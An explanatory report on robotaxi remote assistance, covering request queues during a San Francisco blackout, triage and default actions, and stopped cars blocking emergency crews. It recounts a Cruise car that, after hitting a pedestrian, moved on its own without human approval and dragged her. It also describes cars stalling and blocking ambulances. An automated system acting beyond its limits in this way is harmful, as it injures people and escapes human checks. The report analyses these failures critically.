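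Working conditions and training also vary by company. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, and May Mobility's get a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Motional trains people for about 60 days, and Waymo recertifies its staff every six months.

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles receive help. Tesla named its two centres but did not say how many people work in them. Waymo also withheld its internal rules and any record of crashes or near misses to which remote advice had contributed. It classed its ratio of staff to vehicles as confidential, although anyone can calculate it from the staff and vehicle totals Waymo has published.

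Waymo argues that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because the cars resolve most of them without help. That is a fair point about driving skill, but to judge whether 70 people are enough in an emergency, a regulator needs to know how many requests the cars can't resolve and how long each one takes.

Motional reported that the share of its remote interactions involving unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 percent in 2022 to about 6 percent now. This suggests that its cars have become better at getting around these obstacles, but it doesn't show that they need less help overall, because the total number of remote interactions could have risen.

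Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's remote operations, but accepted that remote assistance is not inherently unsafe and may be an important backup. A California bill would set requirements for remote assistants and local incident technicians and impose civil penalties for violations, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026).

### When many cars ask at once

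Suppose a company has 40 remote staff and each request takes 30 seconds, so together they can answer 80 requests a minute. On a normal day the fleet sends about 60 a minute. If the requests are unrelated, because one car has met a fallen branch and another a badly parked van, the number varies slightly from minute to minute. It exceeds 80 in about one minute in 200, and the staff soon catch up.

A power cut breaks this pattern because it gives many cars the same problem at the same time. Suppose requests rise to 100 a minute. The staff still answer 80, so the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue waits 7.5 minutes for an answer. Even if requests then fall back to 60 a minute, the staff need another half hour to clear the queue.

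Ten more people would have prevented all of this. But waiting cars can make the shortage worse by blocking others. If every 50 waiting cars cause one extra request a minute, the queue passes 800 in the first half hour.

Waymo's cars usually resolve most of their requests for help before a person answers, which keeps the queue short. During the San Francisco blackout, cars that had asked for help at dark traffic signals instead waited for a reply, Waymo told the state commission.

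A shortage of staff may not be the whole explanation. Even if the day's 7,000 or so crossings of dark signals had all happened within one hour and each had needed an answer, the cars would have sent about 117 requests a minute. Seventy people taking 30 seconds per request could answer 140. This check is rough, because Waymo's figure of 70 dates from two months later and the 30 seconds is an assumption. Still, it suggests that answers took longer than 30 seconds, that the cars sent many other requests, or that only some of the staff could answer these ones. Waymo assigns each request only to people certified for that type of question.

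This fits Smith's suggestion, which Smith labelled speculation, that Waymo had managed the queue poorly. Smith had seen the same weakness elsewhere in the industry and wrote that it could create "spiraling delays" beyond those caused by the shortage. For example, staff may open requests from cars that have already driven away, or pass a difficult request from person to person while it keeps its place in line.

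Smith also noticed in the images from that night that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which staff answer requests matters. Suppose car B asks for help with a left turn, and car A, coming the other way, then stops across its path and asks for help too. If staff answer in order of arrival, B gets advice it can't use until A moves. By then the advice may be out of date, in which case B has to ask again and wait another 7.5 minutes. Answering A first frees both cars, but software that treats every car separately has no record that A is blocking B.

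### How can a company keep the queue short?

Triage means answering the most urgent requests first. If 10 of the 100 requests each minute come from cars that are blocking a junction or an ambulance, and the staff answer those at once, they have 70 answers a minute left for the other 90. The queue still grows by 20 a minute, but after half an hour a new ordinary request waits only about a minute longer than it would without triage, 8.6 minutes instead of 7.5.

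But the sorting has to be automatic. If a person spent 5 seconds sorting each request, the staff could answer only 63 a minute, and the queue would grow almost twice as fast. According to SFCTA, Waymo told San Francisco's supervisors that it had created a triage-type system for operational problems.

People on the street can often tell which car matters most, but they need a way to report it. During the blackout, city staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood compared this with the 30 seconds that the law requires, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo has since increased training for the people who answer the hotline.

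A batch answer settles the same question for many cars. If 70 percent of the 600 waiting cars need help with dark signals, one message can release 420 of them. If the message also prevents new requests about dark signals, only 30 new requests arrive each minute, and the staff can clear the other 180 cars in less than 4 minutes. Waymo's remedy after the blackout works this way, and a sudden rise in requests about dark signals now also triggers an internal alert.

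A mistake in a batch answer, however, reaches every car at once. A power cut may leave some signals working, and a police officer may be directing traffic at one junction but not at the next. A batch answer should therefore give only the shared fact that the power is out in the area, and let each car check whether its junction is clear.

A third method is to give each car a default action, which it carries out if nobody answers within a time limit. With a limit of 2 minutes, the queue in the example never holds more than about 160 cars, because the staff can answer that many in 2 minutes. About 20 cars a minute reach the limit and carry out the default action.

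A robot that gets no answer could proceed by default or move out of the way. Proceeding gives up whatever protection the question provided. If staff would have told one car in 200 to stay put, and 20 cars a minute got no answer, one car would wrongly proceed every 10 minutes. Aurora chose the more cautious default. A truck that gets no answer "for whatever reason" carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway, although choosing a safe place to stop is a separate problem.

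Those three words cover slow answers, which several other replies leave out. Motional, Nuro and Waymo describe what their cars do when the connection fails, but the problem in the blackout was slow answers. A time limit covers both cases because it depends only on whether an answer has arrived.

Companies can also take cars off the road before the queue gets long. Zoox said in its reply that it monitors how busy its staff are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more people or moves work to another centre. In the example, a company that acts after 5 minutes has 100 cars waiting instead of 600. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after its requests surged.

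Suspending service early takes away rides when people may need them most. The blackout, for example, also disrupted the city's trains, Axios reported. Suspension also works slowly, as it did in the blackout, because it stops only new trips. The supervisors asked about using workers from delivery companies such as DoorDash. Those workers could move a stalled car by hand, but they wouldn't shorten the queue of cars waiting for advice.

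For an event like the blackout, batch answers help most because nobody has to answer the same question repeatedly. But someone has to recognise the event and send the message, so a company also needs a default action that doesn't depend on either step.

### When the answer is wrong

Staff who fall behind are under pressure to hurry. In the example, cutting each answer from 30 seconds to 24 would let 40 people answer all 100 requests a minute, and the queue would stop growing. But if the share of wrong answers rose from one in 1,000 to one in 200, the number of wrong answers would rise from about 5 an hour to 30, and some of them might send a car into danger.

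Those error rates are invented because public evidence is scarce. The companies' replies describe training, audits and tests but give no error rates, and the only experiment that Markey's office cites concerns delay in remote driving, not workload. Waymo judges its staff on correctness and handling time. It also withdraws a person's certification immediately after a mistake, which gives staff a strong reason not to guess.

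The clearest documented error is the remote assistant's wrong "No" about the school bus in Austin in January 2026. NTSB is still investigating and hasn't said why the assistant gave that answer. Markey's office has asked whether the assistant held a US driving licence. Waymo uses assistants with foreign licences, but this one worked in Michigan, so that is an unlikely explanation. The wording of the car's question may have contributed, because it combined whether the vehicle was a school bus with whether its signals were on, and a "No" doesn't show which part the assistant was answering.

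All seven companies say their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. The claim is more believable when the car can check the advice itself. For example, it can reject a path that leads into a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist. If the car asked a question because its software was unsure, it has much less basis for rejecting the answer.

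Suppose the software estimates a 60 percent chance that a bus's signals are on, and that staff answer such questions correctly 99 times in 100. After a "No", the chance that the signals are on is

(0.6 × 0.01) / (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.99) = 1.5 percent.

If hurried staff answer correctly only 90 percent of the time, the chance after a "No" is about 14 percent. A robot whose software is still set to the higher accuracy will drive on anyway.

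One remedy is to require two people to answer separately before a car passes a possible school bus. If each is right 90 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that the bus's signals are on after two "No" answers is 1.8 percent, so two hurried answers are nearly as good as one careful one. Only a "No" needs this second check, since the car stays put after a "Yes". But two people who look at the same blurred image, or read the same ambiguous question, may well make the same mistake.

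## When is stopping the dangerous choice?

When a driverless car gets no answer from its remote staff, it usually falls back to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state. The term comes from J3016, a standard vocabulary published by the engineering society SAE, and it is misleading. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that J3016 describes a stopped state meant to reduce the risk of a crash, and that the remaining risk doesn't have to be the lowest achievable. The description also leaves out harm without a crash, such as a patient's long wait for an ambulance stuck behind the car.

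### Where should the car stop?

A car can stop in its lane, pull over, or drive to a place off the road, such as a car park or depot. Each option avoids one danger but adds another.

| Option | Danger it avoids | Danger it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Further driving with faulty or confused software | Another driver hits the car, or the car blocks an ambulance |
| Pull over | Standing in traffic | The car crosses a cycle lane, or drives over someone it hasn't detected |
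| Leave the road | Standing on the road at all | The car drives farthest while something is wrong |

Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, based a car's response to a fault on how much of the car still worked. It published the scheme in a filing with California's utilities commission (Cruise, 2024). If a safety system had a tolerable fault, the car finished its trip under stricter limits and drove back for repair. If the fault was more serious, the car pulled over. If the main driving software partly failed, a backup slowed the car gradually while steering it clear of places such as intersections. If the main software failed completely, the car stopped quickly in its lane.

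This makes some sense, because a less capable car then has less driving to do. But the danger also depends on the road. According to the same filing, most drivers respond within 1.5 seconds to an obvious hazard straight ahead. If they then brake at 5 metres per second squared, they need about 29 metres to stop from 25 miles per hour and about 128 metres from 65. Stopping in the lane is therefore fairly safe on a slow street with a clear view, but dangerous just past a bend on a freeway. On a railway crossing, it could be the worst of the three options.

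Unlike a broken car, a car that can't reliably interpret its surroundings still has working motors, brakes and steering, so it is able to pull over. But its software may be wrong about what is beside or underneath it.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a four-lane street in San Francisco against the pedestrian signal. She had crossed the lane of an empty Cruise robotaxi and stopped in the next one because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her at about 22 miles per hour and drove off. The impact threw her in front of the robotaxi, which hit her at 18.6 miles per hour and ran over her.

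The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. A twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 miles per hour, and made its final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact. She survived with severe injuries.

The engineering firm Exponent, whose analysis is part of Cruise's filing, traced the second movement to two mistakes. Just before the impact, the laser sensors that the collision software relied on could detect only the woman's raised leg, which pointed toward the next lane, so the software recorded a collision with the side of the car. Cruise had programmed the car to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision like this one, but to stop in the outermost lane after a side collision.

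The car was already in that lane, but the map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software rejected the position and drove on to find another. Cruise's cars could search like this for up to 100 feet. This one stopped sooner because the woman's body interfered with the wheels, and the software treated the resulting difference in wheel speeds as a fault.

This was mainly a perception error, in the sense that the existing rules would have kept the car still if the software had located the impact correctly. But the rules let a car that had just hit something drive on without human approval. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed some sort of impact and would not have continued without investigating.

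The car would not have had to wait long for remote help. Cruise's remote staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over, and one of them reported seeing the woman flung onto the hood. Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote help after any detected collision, even under public pressure to keep roads clear. Koopman also suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxi stalls could have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move so readily. That is plausible, since the cars pulled over to get out of active traffic, but no published document shows that complaints influenced the design of this manoeuvre.

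The evidence about the crash comes largely from Cruise. Cruise and General Motors were both clients of Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that wrote the main report, and Smith (2024) notes that the report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. Parts of Exponent's analysis are blacked out. Still, Cruise had reason to hide the most important facts, and later accepted them in a criminal case. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise left the dragging out of its crash report to NHTSA and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement.

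It is less certain whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent wrote that the collision may not have been avoidable. Citing another page of Exponent's analysis, Koopman replies that the car could have stopped in time if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. She was then 21.5 feet ahead and the car was doing 18.4 miles per hour, so it would have had to brake at about 5.2 metres per second squared to stop before reaching her. Good tyres on a dry road allow considerably harder braking, leaving a little time for the brakes to respond. This favours Koopman's view.

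California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars because the software might make them pull over "instead of remaining stationary" after a collision, according to an announcement printed by Autonomous Vehicle International.

### What harm do stopped vehicles do?

Although Cruise's car did its worst damage by moving, most complaints from fire departments are about cars that didn't move or that stopped in the wrong place.

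On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless vehicles about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency workers. The letter (NHTSA, 2026) describes cars that blocked ambulances and firefighters, drove into active emergency scenes, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency", the vehicle-safety term for a system that can't do its job even though no part has failed. He rejected the idea that emergency scenes are edge cases.

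The letter is good evidence that NHTSA considers the problem widespread, but it contains no incident count, company names or mention of injuries. It also groups together two opposite failures, cars that block an ambulance when they should move and cars that drive into a fire scene when they should stop or turn away. Making every car more likely to move could reduce the first failure but worsen the second.

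Fire department records are more specific. By August 2023, San Francisco's department had tracked 55 episodes in six months, according to KALW (2023). In reports printed by Mission Local (2023), a Waymo delayed a fire engine leaving its station for an urgent call by more than two minutes on 5 June. Two days later, a driverless car blocked the same engine for more than eight minutes while firefighters dealt remotely with a Waymo employee.

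CTIF's *Self driving AI powered taxis keep interfering with fire scenes in California* lists more cases from that period. One car sat still on a one-way street, so a fire truck had to back up and take another route to a burning building. Others blocked firehouse driveways, and another station had to send an ambulance to a medical emergency. After a mass shooting, a robotaxi blocked one lane in front of emergency crews, but a second lane was open.

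The December 2025 blackout produced the most detailed records. SFMTA gives three cases from the fire department's dispatch logs:

- At the substation fire that caused the outage, a Waymo blocked traffic, and firefighters had to spend time moving it to make room for more units.
- An ambulance crew set out at 5:14 p.m. and met a disabled Waymo. City staff called the company at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
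- At a fire near Grant Avenue, the first unit arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo blocked another unit on its way. A dispatcher was still on hold with the company 21 minutes after the city had first told robotaxi operators to avoid the area.

None of these records shows that a delay injured anyone. The filing doesn't include the ambulance patient's condition or outcome, and forty minutes could be fatal after a cardiac arrest but make little difference to a sprained ankle. The city keeps its logs to run its services, not to follow patients or measure the effects of robotaxis, so they can't show whether a delay injured someone either. SFMTA says it is difficult to separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the outage.

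Two articles from 2026 also describe Waymo vehicles blocking emergency vehicles, and neither links the blockage to an injury. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) describes a Waymo that blocked ambulances in Austin during an active shooting in March. *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (Shepardson, 2026) cites local reports that a Waymo partly blocked fire trucks on their way to a burning apartment building in Dallas in May.

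The burden on emergency crews is better established, because firefighters can't fight a fire while they're moving a car. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency department, told city supervisors in March 2026 that her colleagues were becoming "default roadside assistance" for robotaxis. On the day of the blackout, the fire department received 58 percent more calls than usual, so it had less time to move cars.

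Passengers and other travellers also lose time, as they did in Wuhan. After San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026, the jam that included stalled Waymos also trapped city shuttle buses, according to a letter from Mayor Daniel Lurie quoted in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026).

### Do cautious cars cause rear-end crashes?

Stopping can injure people directly if the driver behind doesn't react in time. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) states that 58 percent of the automated-vehicle crashes reported in the state from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. The figure comes from a study of crashes at intersections.

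That share is high, but it doesn't show that the cars stopped when they shouldn't have. Drivers also rear-end cars that have stopped correctly at a red light. A fleet that rarely causes other kinds of crash will have a large share of rear-end crashes even if it has few of them per mile. Many of the cars in those years also had a test driver on board.

Braking is the wrong response when the hazard is behind the car, because it brings the two closer together, though it is normally the cautious choice. In August 2024, Cruise recalled 1,194 driving systems because they might brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind, according to Vehicle Safety Recalls' *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024). NHTSA had investigated complaints that Cruise's cars braked too hard and that other vehicles then hit them from behind.

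### What do crash rates leave out?

These harms have to be weighed against the crashes that driverless cars prevent. Waymo has published comparisons in which its cars have substantially fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. If that advantage holds as the fleet grows, it could easily outweigh many blocked streets.

Government totals alone can't confirm the comparison. According to the California State Assembly paper, companies reported 927 crashes to NHTSA in the year before June 2026. Since 2021, they had reported 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths. These totals combine several companies and don't include matching mileage, so they don't give a crash rate for any one fleet.

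Even a perfectly measured crash rate would leave out most harm from blocked roads. It would include a driver hitting a stationary robotaxi, but not a patient getting worse because an ambulance is stuck behind one. It may also leave out a crash between two other cars that swerve around the robotaxi, if nobody connects that crash with the stopped vehicle.

The crash rate alone can make a change look better than it is. Suppose a company programs its cars to stop at the slightest doubt. Crashes fall by ten a year, but the cars spend an extra 5,000 hours standing in traffic lanes. The crash rate shows only the improvement. To judge the change, a regulator would also need the length and location of the stops and the number of emergency vehicles they delayed.

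A fair comparison would need the same figures for human-driven cars, which also break down, double-park and block ambulances. San Francisco's incident reports from the blackout cover only robotaxis, so they don't show how often human-driven cars would have blocked the same streets.

### How long is it worth waiting?

A car that is unsure whether it can safely move has to compare the cost of waiting with the risk that waiting would remove. Let c be the cost of waiting for one second, H the harm of an accident, and p the chance of that accident if the car moves now, assuming that waiting for a person to check the scene would remove the chance completely. Waiting is worthwhile only if

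c × expected wait < p × H,

or, dividing by c,

expected wait < pH / c.

Suppose a serious injury counts as 1,000,000 points of harm, a car stopped on a quiet street causes other people 2 points a second, and a stopped car with an ambulance stuck behind it causes 50.

| Situation | p | c | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic bag ahead, quiet street | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 | Half a second |
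| Unexplained bump, quiet street | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 500 seconds |
| Unexplained bump, ambulance behind | 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 20 seconds |
| Car has just hit a person and lost track of them, ambulance behind | 1 in 10 | 50 | 2,000 seconds |

The last row resembles the Cruise crash, with an ambulance added to make the case for moving as strong as possible. The car should still wait up to 33 minutes, and Cruise's staff connected within five seconds. A 30-second wait is worthwhile unless the chance of hurting someone by moving is below about 1 in 670. A car that has just run over something can't establish that the risk is that low, so moving at once was wrong by a wide margin, even if the points are far from exact.

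At a dark traffic signal, the expected wait matters more. Suppose that crossing without confirmation carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious injury, and that a stopped car at this busy junction adds a penalty of 10 points a second. Waiting is then worthwhile for up to 100 seconds. On an ordinary day an answer takes 30 seconds, so the car should wait. With the 7.5-minute queue from the earlier blackout example, it shouldn't wait where it is. If it can roll to the kerb with much less risk than crossing, it should do that and wait there, where its c is close to zero.

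Whether a car should keep waiting for remote staff depends on how much longer the answer will take, not on how long it has already waited. A car that has waited 90 seconds and expects an answer in 10 more should stay, but one that has waited 10 seconds and learns that the queue is 450 seconds long should look for another option now. Remote staff can also be wrong. If their check would remove only half the risk, the longest worthwhile wait is half what it would be if the check removed all of it.

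### Why are p and c hard to know?

The accidents that matter are rare, so engineers have little data to estimate p. To measure a chance of 1 in 100,000 even roughly, they would need several hundred thousand similar situations, and road tests can't safely recreate one in which a person is trapped under a car.

The estimate is also least reliable when it matters most, because the software that calculates p is the same software that has misinterpreted the scene. Cruise's car had lost track of the woman before it hit her and then misidentified where the impact occurred, so any estimate based on its own records would have been far too low. One safeguard is to set a minimum for p after any collision, regardless of what the sensors report afterward.

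The harm done by waiting, c, depends largely on things the car can't detect. Blocking an empty street does almost no harm until a fire engine turns into it, and the engine may already be on its way from a station two kilometres away. The fire department can alert the company before the car could detect the engine, and the company can then raise c for every car nearby.

The harm also rises steeply when several cars stop together. Suppose ten vehicles a minute use a street with two lanes in the same direction, and a robotaxi stops in one lane. If each driver loses 5 seconds getting past, the total delay over ten minutes is 500 seconds. If a second robotaxi stops beside the first, nobody gets past. After ten minutes, 100 vehicles have waited an average of five minutes each, for a total of 30,000 seconds, 60 times the delay with one stopped robotaxi.

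If each robotaxi counts only its own delay to traffic, both will wait far too long, even though moving either one would reopen a lane. The value of c should account for the other stopped vehicles, and the company's central computer is better placed to supply it than either car. Sam Gebler, the president of San Francisco's firefighters' union, described a similar chain reaction to supervisors, saying that the rest of a line of robotaxis "turn into paperweights" if the first doesn't know what to do.

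A company that sets these numbers has a reason to set c too low, because it loses little when its car delays a bus full of strangers. After a month of embarrassing videos, it may set c too high and make its cars move too soon. Outsiders would find either error hard to detect because the values are inside the company's software.

### What do the rules require now?

California has the most detailed rules on stopped driverless vehicles. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted them on 28 April 2026, and the parts on emergency response took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026).

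California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises companies' main duties. When local emergency officials close off an area electronically, a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes and keep others out. It must answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds and give them a way to move a car by hand. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the company's plan for emergency workers must explain how to remove a vehicle from the road.

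Police can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. Covington dates this power to 1 July 2026, but the California State Assembly paper gives 1 January, which would be before the DMV adopted the rules. The company has 72 hours to send the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer reports a clear danger of injury.

A notice carries no set penalty, and the Assembly paper says it is unclear what the DMV will do with one. The DMV can also take stronger action, such as limiting a company's fleet size, hours, speeds or locations without suspending its whole permit, as it did when it banned Waymo from driving on freeways.

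Companies must also report each "vehicle immobilization", including how long it lasted, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's cars stopped at once. But the definition covers only cars that people have to retrieve or drive away, so Waymo would have had to report only about 64 of its 1,593 stops in the blackout. A company would not have to report a car that blocked a junction for 20 minutes while it waited for remote advice and then left.

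The rules require companies to describe how their cars reach a minimal risk condition, and how a car will make a controlled stop if it can't reach one. They don't appear to specify which place is safest. That is reasonable, since the answer depends on the road and the fault, but it leaves the hardest choice to each company. Lurie wants the state to go further, and asked in his July letter that companies prove their cars can cope with large crowds and changing traffic before deploying them. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported other major events, including World Cup matches.

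There is no equivalent federal rule. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) notes that NHTSA's July letter is a call to action that sets no performance standard, though the agency can still use its enforcement powers. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* says the agency has begun work on national performance standards and on its first major guidance for developers since 2017. The guidance is to cover the three subjects most relevant here: emergency workers, remote assistance and what a car should do after a crash.

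Representative Kevin Mullin has introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which would impose duties like California's nationwide. It would require a hotline that answers within 30 seconds and cars that comply within two minutes with an order to avoid an area, with civil penalties for violations. NHTSA would have two years to set minimum standards for how the vehicles support emergency workers. Congress had not passed the bill when Fischer described it on 31 July 2026.

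The United Nations forum for vehicle standards adopted its first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026; Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers will have to run a safety management system and present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe.

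According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the rules will be UN Regulation 185, and late changes to the draft affected what a vehicle must do when it can't continue. UN vehicle regulations normally take effect at least six months after adoption, so this one probably doesn't apply yet. It will bind only countries that choose to apply it.

By late July, China had lifted the suspension of new permits that followed the Wuhan stoppage. During the suspension, companies couldn't add cars, start tests or enter new cities, according to Gioino. A suspension like this only limits how many cars can stall together, while the draft national standard for automated vehicles would change what each car does when it loses contact with its operator.

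### Caution by default, or a duty to clear the road?

The argument for caution is that a wrong movement can injure someone quickly. Cruise's car made a bad collision much worse in only seven seconds. Delays usually build up more slowly, and people can often still respond by sending an ambulance another way or moving the car by hand. A stationary car is also easier for others to deal with than one that may set off at any moment. When emergency crews reached the Cruise car eight minutes after the crash, they asked the remote staff to keep it still while they freed the woman.

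The case for a duty to clear the road starts with the people harmed by waiting, such as a patient on the far side of a blocked junction who never agreed to be delayed so that a robotaxi could reduce its uncertainty before moving. Human drivers who impede emergency crews face fines and even jail, as Morrison's letter points out. SFMTA is also concerned about disasters larger than the blackout. After a major earthquake, stalled cars could block evacuation routes while broken gas lines start fires, and nobody could spare a firefighter for each car. Larger fleets would make this worse.

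Much of the disagreement disappears if the duty to clear the road falls on the company and not on the car's software. The company can send a worker, answer its hotline promptly, or keep its cars out of the area, none of which requires a stuck car to move by itself. A deadline of a few minutes also gives the company a reason to employ enough people, which shortens the wait for every car.

The software can then follow different rules for different kinds of doubt. If a car is unsure about an unlit traffic light and has hit nothing, it should leave the traffic lane soon, provided it can detect a clear path to the kerb. If it may have touched a person, it should stay still until somebody has checked around and underneath it, even if an ambulance is waiting behind.

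California's two-minute order needs the same exception for a car that has just hit someone. The DMV announced that any car already inside a closed area must leave, and mentioned no such exception. Emergency officials may well close the area because of the collision. If the software ranks the order to leave above the rule to stay still, the car could drag the person it hit, as happened in San Francisco in October 2023.
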